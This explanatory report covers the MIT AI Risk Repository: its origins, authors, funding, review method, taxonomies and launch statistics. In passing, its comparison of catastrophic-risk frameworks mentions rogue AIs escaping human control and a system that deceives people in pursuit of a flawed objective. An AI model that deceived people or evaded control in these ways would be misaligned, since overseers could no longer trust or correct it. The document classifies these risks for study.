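# The MIT AI Risk Repository: origins, team and August 2024 launch

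## Why the repository was made: many lists of AI risks and no common one

The MIT AI Risk Repository is a free online collection of the risks that researchers, companies and public bodies have associated with artificial intelligence. MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, released it on 14 August 2024 with co-authors in Australia and Europe. It consists of a paper, a database, two classification schemes and a website. The paper, *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), describes how the team took 777 risks from 43 published documents. The AI Risk Database is a spreadsheet with one row for each risk, including the source, a quotation and a page number.

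Each of those 43 published documents is a risk framework, meaning it sorts AI risks into named categories. One of them, by Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind, divides the risks of language models (the technology behind chatbots) into six areas, including misinformation and malicious uses. The MIT team built two taxonomies, or sets of defined categories, of its own. The Causal Taxonomy sorts risks by who or what causes them, whether they are intentional, and whether they arise before or after an AI system goes into use. The Domain Taxonomy sorts risks by subject, into seven domains and 23 subdomains. The team calls the database "living" and promises to keep extending it. The journal version, *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), covers 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks.

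A risk framework lists harms that could occur, while an incident database records events that people say have happened. The best-known is the AI Incident Database, whose examples include a self-driving car that killed a pedestrian, a trading algorithm that set off a "flash crash", and a facial recognition system that led police to arrest an innocent person. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, by its editors Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), defines an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event" involving an AI system. The editors require at least one report of each incident, whereas a risk can enter a framework if its author thinks the harm could occur. The distinction is not quite strict, since the editors also keep a class of "issues" for harms that nobody has yet observed. The MIT team has since connected the two kinds of record through its AI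 Incident Tracker, described in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, which uses a language model to sort incident reports into the repository's categories.

### The missing checklist

The repository began as preparation for a different study. Peter Slattery, who led the project, told VentureBeat (*MIT releases comprehensive database of AI risks*) that the team had set out to learn how organisations were responding to AI risks. For that, they wanted "a fully comprehensive overview of AI risks to use as a checklist". He said the existing classifications turned out to be "like pieces of a jigsaw puzzle", each useful but incomplete.

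The team needed a complete list of risks for the kind of study it had in mind. Neil Thompson, who directs MIT FutureTech, said in the launch announcement from MIT CSAIL, the university's computer science and AI laboratory, that the group wanted to find shortcomings in organisations' responses, such as everyone attending to one type of risk while overlooking another of similar importance. If the list omitted a risk, researchers could not use it to find the same omission in a company's plans. Slattery told VentureBeat that people in the team's position had had to either spend a great deal of time reviewing a scattered literature or rely on a few frameworks and perhaps miss something relevant. The team chose to review the literature and then published what it had compiled.

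Slattery gave three purposes for the repository in an interview a week after its release, *MIT Researchers Create an AI Risk Repository* (MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, 2024). It was meant to give newcomers an overview of the field and to show people already working on AI risk in policy and practice where their efforts overlapped and where they failed to connect. It was also meant to support the team's own research on how organisations respond, which is where the project had started. Slattery added that when the team contacted people in risk evaluation and policy, it found that they "faced similar challenges" because there was no comprehensive compilation.

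That last remark is the main reason to think that anyone outside the group needed the repository, though Slattery did not say how many people the team had spoken to. Two co-authors, who can plausibly speak about their own work but also had a hand in the repository, gave more specific accounts to MIT CSAIL. Soroush Pour, chief executive of the AI testing company Harmony Intelligence, said that without such a database it is unclear which risks an evaluator should look for or which tests to run. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced technology, said that new governance bodies needed a fuller picture of the risks they were meant to address.

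### The argument against many lists

The paper's introduction turns this practical difficulty into a general argument. It begins by noting that researchers and practitioners had written many lists of AI risks, but no list had become the standard. It describes the result as "diverse and disparate".

Frameworks may also use the same word for different harms. The 2024 paper cites two documents that do this with "privacy" but does not explain how they differ. The 2026 version gives a clearer example, in which one framework uses the word for a model leaking sensitive information from its training data and another uses it for freedom from government surveillance. A reader who consulted only the first would not learn about the surveillance problem. Slattery and colleagues compare this to what psychologists call jingle-jangle fallacies, in which people use one name for different things or different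 names for one thing.

Most lists of AI risks that review earlier work are narrative reviews, in which the writer uses judgement to choose what to discuss. A systematic review finds and selects sources by rules stated in advance, so that others can check what it might have missed. Slattery and colleagues also hold the lists to a standard from information systems research, published by Nickerson, Varshney and Muntermann in 2013. By this standard, good categories do not overlap (mutual exclusivity), leave nothing out (collective exhaustivity), and are no more numerous than necessary (parsimony). The researchers write that AI risk taxonomies generally fall short of this standard, that the taxonomies are static or rest on arbitrary criteria, and that they tend to describe risks without explaining them.

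The argument for the repository is that, without a common list, AI developers present plans that cover too few risks or lack detail, evaluators cannot test thoroughly because they don't know the full range of threats, and policymakers need more outside help to work out what to regulate. Slattery told the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy that people may consult one or two sources, believe they have the whole picture, and proceed "with significant blind spots".

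### Two ways to divide a catastrophe

The paper gives examples of lists that cover similar risks in different ways, including two from June 2023 on large-scale harm from AI.

*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) sorts risks by accountability. It assumes that AI technology has caused harm on the scale of a whole society, then asks up to five yes-or-no questions. The first is whether a unified group is primarily accountable for creating the technology. If not, the harm is Type 1, diffusion of responsibility. If there is such a group but it did not expect the technology to have a major impact, the harm is Type 2, "bigger than expected". If it expected a major impact but not a substantial risk to society, the harm is Type 3, "worse than expected". If it expected the risk but did not intend harm, the harm is Type 4, willful indifference, where the creators accept harm as a side effect of pursuing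 something like profit. The last question divides intended harm into harm by criminals (Type 5) and harm by states (Type 6). The design comes from fault tree analysis, which safety engineers use to make sure they have covered every failure. If the answers to each question cover every possibility, so do the six types.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) names four sources of danger: malicious use, an AI race that pushes companies and armies to cut corners, organizational risks such as accidents and leaks, and rogue AIs that escape human control. It describes these respectively as intentional, environmental or structural, accidental, and internal causes. Five cases that appear in both works are classified as follows.

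| Case | By accountability | By source of danger |
|---|---|---|
| Terrorists use AI as a weapon | Type 5, criminal weaponization | Malicious use |
| States deploy AI weapons | Type 6, state weaponization | AI race |
| Firms automate under competitive pressure until society depends on the machines | Type 1, diffusion of responsibility | AI race |
| A system leaks from a laboratory | Type 2, bigger than expected | Organizational risks |
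| A system deceives people in pursuit of a flawed objective | Type 3, worse than expected | Rogue AIs |

The two frameworks' categories do not match. "AI race" includes cases from Types 1 and 6, and nothing in the decision tree corresponds to rogue AIs, because its questions are about a system's creators and never about the system's aims. A count of frameworks that mention an AI race would miss Critch and Russell's, although it contains a long story about competing companies that automate themselves beyond human control. The two also differ in what they treat as the worst case. Hendrycks and colleagues explicitly discuss human extinction as one form of existential catastrophe. Critch and Russell mention extinction too, but as *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes, their scheme does not explicitly consider everyone being killed as an outcome.

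Critch and Russell want to know whose conduct to change, while Hendrycks and colleagues want to know where to intervene. A regulator could use both lists. The example is good evidence that the lists are hard to combine, but weaker evidence that having several of them misleads anyone.

### What the paper documents and what it infers

The claims about the literature mostly hold up against the paper's own counts. Of the 43 documents, Slattery and colleagues class 16 as narrative reviews, six as systematic reviews and two as scoping reviews (which map a field by a planned search), and they found that most documents did not describe their method in any detail. Narrative reviews are therefore in the majority among the reviews, though the introduction names only two exceptions and the count gives eight. On vocabulary the finding is starker. Only three documents defined risk at all, and they did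 so in three ways: as the impact of uncertainty on objectives, as the consequence of an event combined with its likelihood, and as a product,

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability.

The lists are also incomplete. The average framework touched on about a third of the repository's subdomains, and none touched on all of them.

The charge about taxonomic standards has less support. None of the paper's tables scores the 43 documents against the criteria of Nickerson and colleagues, and *TASRA*, which the paper cites on the same page, is an exception to the complaint about exhaustivity, because Critch and Russell built it to be exhaustive. They also warn that exhaustivity guarantees little, since sorting risks by whether the day of the month is a prime number would be exhaustive but useless. The repository does not meet the full standard either, as its makers acknowledge that the domains of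 their Domain Taxonomy overlap. The 2026 version by Slattery and colleagues makes a weaker claim that is easier to defend, which is that existing taxonomies "vary considerably" in how well they follow best practice, with many giving up exclusivity for coverage and others giving up coverage for brevity.

The paper largely infers the harms of having no common list. For developers, it cites safety policies from Anthropic and Google DeepMind that cover a narrow set of risks, but it does not show that the lack of a common list made them narrow. A company may deliberately limit such a policy to the gravest dangers. For evaluators and policymakers, the paper gives one example document each. Its wider claim, that muddled concepts hold back cumulative research, relies on studies of online trust and of computer users' competence. It also quotes a joint roadmap in which the United States and the European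 Union call shared terminologies and taxonomies "essential". This shows that governments wanted a common vocabulary, but not how lacking one had affected them. The paper does not compare organisations that worked from a full list with those that worked from a partial one.

The repository's authors seem to have become more cautious about this claim. In 2024 they wrote that developers "are more likely to" present incomplete plans because no canonical list exists, but in 2026 they wrote only that developers "may" do so. Slattery's public remarks were conditional from the start. MIT News relayed Slattery's comment to Forbes that a false sense of shared understanding "could lead to critical oversights".

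Outside evidence that lists of AI risks are numerous and lack a common standard is stronger than the evidence that this causes harm. Within weeks of the launch, Paeth and colleagues observed that taxonomies of AI risks and harms had become so abundant that researchers were producing studies of the studies. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) compares entries from the repository and the AI Incident Database with risks that developers had listed in the documentation of nearly half a million models, and finds no standard way to report an AI risk. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) notes that most authors publish their taxonomies as research papers, without the linked, machine-readable formats that would let a computer join one to another. Taniel Yusef of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, who had no part in the project, came closest to giving independent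 testimony of harm, telling MIT CSAIL that studies of risk in niche fields such as military decision support are hard to find. The repository can only partly help with that, because its makers left out frameworks that deal with a single sector.

To act on a common list, an auditor also needs criteria for deciding when a given system poses a given risk, and Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that they do not provide any. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), a framework designed for audits, therefore describes the repository as "a map of the territory, not a tool for traversing it".

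The introduction overstates the number of recorded AI incidents about fourfold. To show that AI already does damage, it states that the AI Incident Database includes over 3,000 "real-world instances" in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm. In September 2024 the database's editors, Paeth and colleagues, counted just over 750 distinct incidents, described in more than 3,000 reports. Several news articles about one crash count as several reports but only one incident. The number of incidents was still well short of 3,000 in September 2026, when the newest entry on the database's home page was incident 1697 and the newest report was number 7977. The introduction to the 2026 version no longer includes the figure, which the argument about fragmentation never depended on.

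## The people and organisations behind it

MIT FutureTech, a laboratory specialising in the economics of computing, released the repository, but a group of behavioural scientists from Australia did much of the work. They had reviewed research for people outside universities, and several were writing about AI safety by early 2023.

### The laboratory at MIT

FutureTech is a joint initiative of MIT CSAIL and the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, a research centre at the university's business school, MIT Sloan. Its members are computer scientists, engineers and economists who study what drives progress in computing and how that progress affects the economy. *MIT FutureTech are hiring for an Operations and Project Management role* (Slattery, 2024) lists some typical papers, on how fast algorithms improve, how industry came to dominate AI research, and what will make computers faster after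 Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip).

A catalogue of risks was a departure for MIT FutureTech. In December 2023 the laboratory advertised four postdoctoral posts, on the consequences of ever-larger AI models, the bottlenecks that might limit AI's effect on growth, automation within business processes, and the effect of better computing on firms' productivity. None involved compiling risks, although the advertisement mentioned risks among the laboratory's interests. By May 2024, with the repository under way, Slattery was listing "What are the risks from AI, and how can we mitigate them?" among the questions FutureTech worked on.

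Neil Thompson launched the laboratory and directs it. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *About Us*, he has undergraduate degrees in physics and international development, master's degrees in computer science, statistics and economics, and a doctorate in business and public policy from Berkeley. He was an assistant professor of innovation and strategy at MIT Sloan, and before that worked at organisations including the consultancy Bain, the World Bank and the Canadian Parliament. He is the risk project's supervising principal investigator, the senior researcher responsible for it.

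### The group from Australia

Four of the repository's ten authors belonged to Ready Research, a behavioural science group formerly called READI. It has a consulting team and an academic arm, which Michael Noetel leads from the University of Queensland. The academic arm uses psychology to help people make important decisions, reduce existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster) and improve global health.

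Noetel is an associate professor of psychology who specialises in evidence synthesis, or drawing conclusions from many studies at once. In the University of Queensland's *Associate Professor Michael Noetel*, he describes more than a decade of work on systematic reviews, meta-analyses (which pool the statistics of earlier studies) and structured surveys of experts. Alexander Saeri has a doctorate in social psychology from the same university and studies how to spread programmes that work. Peter Slattery, whose doctorate is in information systems, co-founded Ready Research. He previously worked at BehaviourWorks Australia, a group at Monash University that organisations often hire to find and summarise academic research. The fourth member was Emily Grundy.

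Several of them were also active in effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to look for ways to do the most good and treats catastrophic risk from AI as a major cause. Slattery organised effective altruism groups in Sydney and Ireland and founded the movement's behavioural science newsletter. Noetel chairs Effective Altruism Australia, which directs more than AU$7.5 million a year to charitable programmes. The group's members often wrote for the Effective Altruism Forum, where a page called *Ready Research* collects their posts. From November 2022, many of the posts were about AI. Slattery wrote a three-part series on building the AI safety community, Saeri wrote about what behavioural science could offer AI governance, and Grundy wrote about why people who want to work on AI safety don't.

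Despite these ties, the launch database shows little sign of being weighted towards extreme risks. Slattery and colleagues count 8% of its entries under unfair discrimination and another 8% under AI systems pursuing their own goals. The team extracted risks from existing documents, so the balance depends largely on what other researchers had chosen to write about, though the team also decided which documents qualified.

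Before the repository, the group had already produced meta-reviews, which examine existing reviews rather than the original research. *Ready Research* includes summaries of two, one on what persuades people to give to charity and one on what changes how much meat and other animal products they eat. The repository is based on the same kind of study, described in the subtitle of its 2024 paper as a "comprehensive meta-review".

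### An earlier database

READI had also tried publishing a research database. Slattery's *Announcing and seeking feedback on the READI philanthropy database project* describes a database of just under 1,000 records of research on how to promote charitable giving, which people could download as a spreadsheet or a file for bibliography software. Most of the records came from READI's review of the charity literature, a fundraising database compiled by David Reinstein, and Slattery's personal collection.

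The announcement probably dates from 2022 or earlier. It uses the name READI and gives Slattery's Monash email address, while the group's forum page used the name Ready Research by December 2022.

Slattery planned to test the idea for three months, partly to learn what similar databases might cost and be worth in other areas of interest to effective altruists, such as forecasting and the long-term future. He thought researchers would use the file, while charity workers would get more from short social media posts about the findings. If the project grew, he wanted to add a "living review" that the team might update every year, and tags that would let someone designing an animal welfare website find the relevant studies at once.

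The AI Risk Database later had filters and a promise of updates too, but this resemblance does not establish that one project led to the other. Slattery traces the repository's origin to the search for a checklist. The contents also differ, since the philanthropy database listed whole studies and the AI Risk Database separates each document into individual risks.

### Slattery's route to MIT

Slattery was recruiting for FutureTech almost eight months before the launch. He posted the four postdoctoral openings on the Effective Altruism Forum on 19 December 2023 and the operations job on 17 May 2024. In July 2024, in the forum discussion *Thoughts on this $16.7M "AI safety" grant?*, he disclosed "past, present, and potential future affiliations" with the laboratory. He said he had joined after asking people he respected what it was like to work with Thompson.

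Slattery led the repository but was not yet a postdoc at MIT when it came out. In the launch announcement, MIT CSAIL called him "an incoming postdoc" and the "current project lead". In September 2024, a profile by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy (IDE) still described him as a visiting scientist who assisted with research operations. MIT CSAIL's directory listed him as a postdoctoral associate by December 2025, and MIT IDE described him as a research scientist by November 2026.

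### Ten authors

The table gives the affiliations the authors listed at launch. The contributions are those listed in the 2026 journal version by Slattery and colleagues, so they also cover work done after the launch. All ten authors reviewed and edited the text.

| Author | Affiliation at launch | Contribution, as recorded in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Peter Slattery | MIT FutureTech; Ready Research | Concept, method, data collection, analysis, first draft |
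| Alexander Saeri | MIT FutureTech; Ready Research | Concept, method, data collection, analysis, first draft, administration |
| Emily Grundy | MIT FutureTech; Ready Research | Concept, method, data collection, analysis |
| Jess Graham | University of Queensland | Method, data collection, analysis |
| Michael Noetel | Ready Research; University of Queensland | Concept, method, first draft, administration, supervision |
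| Risto Uuk | Future of Life Institute; KU Leuven | Supervision |
| James Dao | Harmony Intelligence | Supervision |
| Soroush Pour | Harmony Intelligence | Supervision |
| Stephen Casper | MIT CSAIL | Supervision |
| Neil Thompson | MIT FutureTech | Concept, administration, supervision |

The launch announcement made the collaboration sound broader than this. MIT CSAIL named the University of Queensland, the Future of Life Institute, KU Leuven and Harmony Intelligence as partner "academic institutions", but only the University of Queensland and KU Leuven, in Belgium, are universities. Uuk alone represented both KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, and Dao and Pour represented Harmony Intelligence. MIT CSAIL did not name Ready Research as a partner, although three of the four people credited with collecting the data belonged to it. The 2026 version no longer lists Ready Research among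 the affiliations.

According to an appendix to the 2024 paper, Saeri sorted a first set of 100 risks for the Domain Taxonomy and discussed the results with Slattery. He then sorted another 100 and discussed those with a group that included Slattery and Thompson. The team revised the categories after each round. Saeri sorted the remaining 577 risks alone and presented the result to all the co-authors. Graham used the sorted risks to write detailed descriptions of the subdomains, which the other authors reviewed. For the Causal Taxonomy, the appendix gives the number of people who coded the trial batches but not their names.

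Saeri alone therefore made the initial decision about which subject each of the 777 risks belonged to. This probably helped keep the decisions consistent, but any misreading by Saeri could be repeated throughout the database. In 2026 Slattery and colleagues acknowledged that having two people extract and code each risk would have reduced the chance of error or bias.

### Declared interests and funding

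In 2024 Slattery and colleagues declared that Dao and Pour worked for Harmony Intelligence, "a company that conducts evaluations of AI risks". Such a company could benefit from a widely accepted list of things to test for, and Pour had argued publicly that evaluators needed one. In the 2026 version, Slattery and colleagues added that this potential conflict did not influence the study's design, classifications or conclusions. The record of contributions gives this some support, since it lists neither Dao nor Pour as designing the method or collecting or analysing data.

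Slattery and colleagues do not mention funding in the 2024 declarations. In the 2026 version, they name Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, as the funder and state that it had no role in designing the study or in collecting, analysing, interpreting or reporting the data. They do not give an amount or a date. The statement covers the whole study, including the original search of April 2024, so Coefficient Giving probably paid for at least some of the first version.

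Open Philanthropy had been supporting Thompson for years by then. It recommended $550,688 in November 2020 and $13,277,348 over four years in March 2022, and expected Thompson to use the second grant to hire staff and expand the laboratory. According to MIT CSAIL's *Thompson receives grant, launches FutureTech Research Project*, the money came from Good Ventures, a foundation that Open Philanthropy advised, and paid for the launch of FutureTech. Open Philanthropy recommended another $2,911,324 in July 2023, and its *Massachusetts Institute of Technology AI Trends and Impacts Research* (2025) records a gift of $3.6 million. The four awards total about $20.3 million.

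None of the award descriptions mentions a risk repository. They describe the purpose as research on "modeling the trends and impacts of AI and computing", so the repository cannot be matched to a particular grant. FutureTech also had funding from the National Science Foundation, Microsoft, Accenture, IBM, the MIT-Air Force AI accelerator and MIT Lincoln Laboratory. The repository team does not name any of these as funders of its work.

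Four weeks before the launch, members of the Effective Altruism Forum debated whether the first three grants had been a good use of money. The person who started the discussion said that Thompson's papers seemed to have little to do with existential risk. Slattery replied that the grants were for studying trends in computing, which was useful for AI safety but distinct from it, and that much of the funded work had not yet been published. The critic answered that the money came from Open Philanthropy's programme on potential risks from advanced AI. Both described the grants correctly, since Open Philanthropy describes them as research on computing trends and files them under AI risk.

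Another participant, who had once applied for an internship at FutureTech, thought it was one of the best groups working on the economics of AI. They praised a paper that compared the estimated cost to firms of automating visual tasks with what the firms paid people to do them, but were surprised by the size of the funding because economics research is usually cheap. The repository is much more clearly related to the funder's interest in AI risk than that paper is, but it had not yet been released and nobody in the discussion mentioned it.

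MIT also sent some money to Australia. The University of Queensland's *AI Risk Index* lists a subaward from MIT, running from 2024 to 2027 under Noetel, to study how influential organisations respond to AI risks. The team had originally wanted its checklist for work on this subject.

### The team in late 2026

Half of the original authors have left the project. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, the larger programme that now includes the repository, lists Grundy, Uuk, Dao, Pour and Casper as alumni. Its core team has three newer members: Simon Mylius, an engineer who developed the AI Incident Tracker; Kun Zhao, a behavioural scientist; and Robert Gambee, a software engineer.

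The five who remain are Thompson, Noetel, Graham, Saeri and Slattery. They still publish together, and MIT Sloan credits all five with a 2026 survey of 272 AI experts. Thompson is still the supervisor, Noetel is a senior researcher and Graham is a researcher. Noetel has replaced Slattery as the contact for the repository paper.

Saeri is now the project director and Slattery is the engagement lead. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Team* page already listed them with these titles in March 2026. In November 2026 MIT IDE still described Slattery as the repository's leader, while Saeri directed the wider programme.

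## How the first version was built, April to August 2024

Slattery and colleagues carried out a rapid, or shortened, systematic review. They registered their protocol, or written plan, on the public Open Science Framework in April 2024 and ran their database searches on 4 April. The spreadsheet's cover sheet is dated June 2024 and labels both taxonomies version 0.1, so a working version existed about two months before the launch.

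### Searching for lists

The researchers searched Scopus, a large index of academic publications, and seven servers for preprints (papers posted before peer review). A record had to be in English and contain a term for AI, a term for a classification ("framework", "taxonomy" or "review") and a term for danger ("risk", "harm" or "hazard"). The paper also lists "overview" as a search term, but the word is missing from its printed search string. That may be why *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, entered the database through an expert's suggestion instead of the search.

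To qualify, a document had to propose a structured classification of AI risks that applied across places and industries. The team excluded theses, book chapters and commentaries, documents about one country, sector or tool, and documents that only repeated someone else's scheme. After registering the protocol, it added exclusions for documents about a single category of risk, such as unfair decisions, and for documents about the sources of risk or the process of assessing it.

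Researchers register their rules so that they can't adjust them to suit what they find. Slattery and colleagues disclose both changes and say they wanted to keep only the most relevant documents. The first change still had a drawback, since a list devoted to one subject is likely to cover it in more detail than a general list does. The second must have required some judgement, because the final 43 documents include one called *Sources of Risk of AI Systems*.

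The searches and expert suggestions produced 17,288 different records. Two authors screened 7,945 of them by title and abstract and left the other 9,343 unread. The team then assessed 91 documents in full and accepted 43. The database search supplied 21 of these, and 13 came from citation tracing, which means checking the works an accepted document cites and the later works that cite it. The other nine came from experts, including some who had written documents already accepted, after the team asked them what it was missing.

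Slightly more than half of the documents therefore came from outside the database search. They include *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* by Gabriel and colleagues at Google DeepMind, which covers more subjects than any other document. It came out in the same month as the search, so the databases may not have included it yet. Citation tracing also found the paper by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy on which the team built its Causal Taxonomy.

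### The paper that the software ranked too low

The two screeners could leave so many records unread because they used ASReview, a program that predicts which records a reviewer will find relevant. They first compared their decisions on 23 articles and agreed on 21. They then labelled 264 randomly chosen records as relevant or irrelevant, and ASReview used these labels to rank the rest. It showed a screener the highest-ranked record and re-ranked the others after each decision, a method called active learning. If the ranking is good, the relevant records come early and the screeners can stop before the end.

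The first model ranked records by their words. It gave more weight to words that were frequent in one record but rare in the whole collection, and estimated from them how likely the record was to be relevant. The screeners planned to stop when they had met four conditions:

- they had screened more than 10% of the records
- they had screened at least twice as many records as they expected to be relevant
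- the last 50 records had all been irrelevant
- they had found all four "key papers" that the team already knew to be relevant.

Together these conditions are meant to catch 95% of the relevant records. The screeners met the first three but not the fourth, because one key paper had not appeared. The model had ranked it several thousand records further down. Only the fourth condition revealed this problem, which Slattery and colleagues attribute to a bug in the model.

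Their procedure already called for switching models at this point, because any single model may miss something. The second model used a neural network and sBERT, a tool that represents the meaning of sentences as numbers, so it did not rely on matching individual words. It learned from the labels the screeners had already given, and both screeners found the missing paper within the first two records it showed them. They continued until they had seen another 50 irrelevant records in a row, then used the original kind of model to check the records they had rejected for mistakes.

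This worked for the one omission that the team could detect. It is harder to know how many relevant documents remained among the 9,343 unread records, because the team had only four known papers to test the ranking with, and the final check covered only records the screeners had rejected. The launch version did lack some older documents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative later added a 2018 review of research on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most tasks) and a 2023 framework on harm to animals (*Repository Updates*, 2024). Either the search had missed them or the rules had kept them out. The rule against single categories may well have excluded the animal framework.

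### One risk, from page to row

Five authors divided the documents among them and copied the risks into a spreadsheet, recording each risk's name, description, place in the original classification and page number. One person extracted each risk and one person coded it, assigning it to categories in the two taxonomies. They tried to record risks as the documents presented them, without guessing what the writers had meant. This principle comes from grounded theory, an approach to qualitative research that draws its concepts from the data.

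For example, *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models* (Weidinger et al., 2022) sorts risks into six areas. The second, "Information Hazards", includes the risk "Compromising privacy by leaking sensitive information", which Weidinger and colleagues class as observed rather than anticipated.

PromptRiskDB, an independent website that republishes entries from the database, includes the corresponding row under *Compromising privacy by leaking sensitive information*. The row keeps the original names of the area and the risk, and quotes a sentence about how a language model can "remember" and leak private data from its training material. The codes are as follows.

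| Field | Code |
|---|---|
| Entity | AI |
| Intent | Unintentional |
| Timing | Post-deployment |
| Domain | Privacy & security |
| Subdomain | 2.1, compromise of privacy by leaking or correctly inferring sensitive information |

These codes fit the sentence, because the model does the leaking, nothing suggests that anyone wanted it to, and a leak to users can happen only once there are users. But one could reasonably trace the leak back to the people who chose the training data, and to the time before deployment, when the model memorised it. The coders avoided such questions by following the wording. The republished row also omits the label "observed", so a reader cannot tell from it that Weidinger and colleagues thought the problem already occurred.

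The same group's 2021 report is also among the 43 documents and describes the same danger in slightly different words. PromptRiskDB's *Compromising privacy by leaking private information* shows this description as a separate row in the same subdomain. The repository's 777 entries therefore cover fewer than 777 different dangers.

### Why one taxonomy was not enough

Slattery and colleagues had hoped to sort all the risks into a single classification, but found that the documents divided risks at two levels. Some used categories for how, when or why AI might become dangerous, such as "Diffusion of responsibility". Others listed particular hazards and harms, such as "Noisy Training Data". Neither kind of category fits inside the other, since a privacy leak can be deliberate or accidental and an accident can affect privacy or anything else. The team therefore built two taxonomies and classified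 each risk in both.

Slattery and colleagues used best-fit framework synthesis, which involves starting with a published classification, coding the data with it, and revising it wherever the data do not fit. This is quicker than inventing categories from scratch, but they acknowledge that the starting classification affects how they see everything else.

The team started the Causal Taxonomy from Yampolskiy's *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which was simple, widely cited and clearly defined. It sorts the ways an AI system can become dangerous into eight pathways, based on two times (before or after deployment) and four causes (on purpose, by mistake, because of the environment, or through the system's own development). For example, using a language model to write fake news for political gain falls under Path B, "on purpose" and after deployment.

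The team first split Yampolskiy's causes into two questions, whether the cause lay inside or outside the AI system and whether anyone intended the result. It then revised the scheme in three rounds:

1. Three authors tried it on a set of risks and found "cause" too broad, because intent and timing also seemed to be causes. They replaced it with "actor", which could be an AI, a human, something else or ambiguous. The "something else" had to accommodate a paper that mentioned aliens.
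2. Two authors coded more risks and reduced every question to two main answers and "other".
3. Four experts and potential users reviewed the result. One objected that "actor" confuses agents with tools, since people use guns to kill but guns are not actors. The team changed the word to "entity" and wrote clearer definitions of intent.

The finished Causal Taxonomy has three factors. Entity records whether a human or an AI system causes the risk through a decision or action. Intent records whether the harm is an expected or unexpected outcome of pursuing a goal. Timing records whether the risk arises before or after deployment. The team counted a system as deployed once end users, and not just developers, were using it. Risks that fit both main answers or are unclear go under "other".

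The Domain Taxonomy started with the six areas in Weidinger and colleagues' 2022 paper and also took three rounds. After coding 100 risks, the team added a seventh area for the failures and limitations of AI systems themselves, which were among the most common risks that did not fit. It also expanded the taxonomy to cover security weaknesses, competition between developers, and failures of governance. After coding another 100, it reworded categories that applied only to language models and dropped a separate subcategory for lethal autonomous weapons. The final version places these weapons mainly under misuse because it is usually people who decide to use them. After coding the remaining 577, the team separated AI systems that pursue their own goals from those with dangerous capabilities, since a person could also exploit those capabilities. This brought the number of subdomains to 23.

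### What the launch version found

Two of the 43 documents contributed no risks that the team could code. When the team applied the Causal Taxonomy, it placed 668 entries, lacked enough information to place another 65, and discarded 43 that did not meet its definition of a risk, "the possibility of an unfortunate occurrence" connected with developing or deploying AI. (These figures add up to 776.) The headline total of 777 still includes the discarded entries. The team placed 706 entries in the Domain Taxonomy.

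Of the risks it could classify by cause, the team coded 51% as caused by AI, 34% as caused by humans and 15% as other. It coded 35% as intentional and 37% as unintentional. It coded 65% as arising after deployment and 10% as arising before. The two most common combinations were unintentional harm by an AI system (18%) and intentional harm by a human (17%), both after deployment.

The table shows the results by subject. The last column is the share of the 41 usable documents that mention the domain at least once.

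| Domain | Subdomains | Share of risks | Share of documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Discrimination & toxicity | 3 | 16% | 71% |
| 2. Privacy & security | 2 | 14% | 68% |
| 3. Misinformation | 2 | 7% | 44% |
| 4. Malicious actors & misuse | 3 | 14% | 68% |
| 5. Human-computer interaction | 2 | 8% | 41% |
| 6. Socioeconomic & environmental harms | 6 | 18% | 73% |
| 7. AI system safety, failures & limitations | 5 | 24% | 76% |

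The broadest document, by Gabriel and colleagues, covered 16 of the 23 subdomains, and three documents covered only two each. Only one document covered the welfare and rights of AI systems, the least common subject.

The paper's summary gives average coverage as 7 out of 23 subdomains, or 34%, but 7 is 30% of 23. The summary combines the median number with the mean percentage. In the paper's document-by-document table, the 41 documents have 319 subdomain mentions, so the mean is 7.8, or 34%, while the median is 7. The error is small, and "about a third" is a fair description of average coverage.

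### What low coverage means

Low coverage shows that the lists differ, but it doesn't show that the average list overlooks two-thirds of the risks from AI. The team built the subdomains from the same documents that it then measured against them. When someone combines several people's lists, most of the individual lists will be shorter than the combined one, even if some of the items are trivial or mistaken, so a list can have low coverage without omitting a proven danger.

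Many of the differences in coverage are deliberate. The review by McLean and colleagues covers four subdomains, but the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *The Risks Associated with Artificial General Intelligence* (2024) describes it as a synthesis of 16 articles about artificial general intelligence alone. Critch and Russell's framework also covers four, because it sorts harms by accountability and does not use most of the Domain Taxonomy's subjects as categories.

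The result also depends on how finely the team divided the subject. When coverage is measured by the seven domains instead of the 23 subdomains, the average document covers 65%, and five documents cover all seven. The starting point may matter too, because the taxonomy began as Weidinger and colleagues' own. Their three documents cover 13, 13 and 15 subdomains, well above average. They may simply be broad, which was one reason the team started from them, but a different starting taxonomy might have ranked the documents differently.

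The finding supports the team's original worry about blind spots, because any one published list will probably leave out several subjects that other researchers consider important.

### What the percentages count

The coders followed the wording of their sources when assigning causes, so the 51% figure for AI doesn't measure how often AI systems are to blame. Slattery and colleagues point out that researchers who write about bias may hold developers ultimately responsible, yet write sentences that begin "the model generates". As a result, 82% of the entries on unfair discrimination have AI as the cause. Slattery and colleagues add that reducing many of these risks would require a person to do something differently.

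The 10% of risks classed as arising before deployment includes only those that are clearly placed there in the sources. Another 24% are classed as "other", which includes risks that arise at both stages, such as the energy that generative models consume in training and in use. The gap between the 10% and the 65% classed as arising after deployment suggests that the documents focus more on AI systems in use than on decisions during development, but it doesn't show that development is six times safer.

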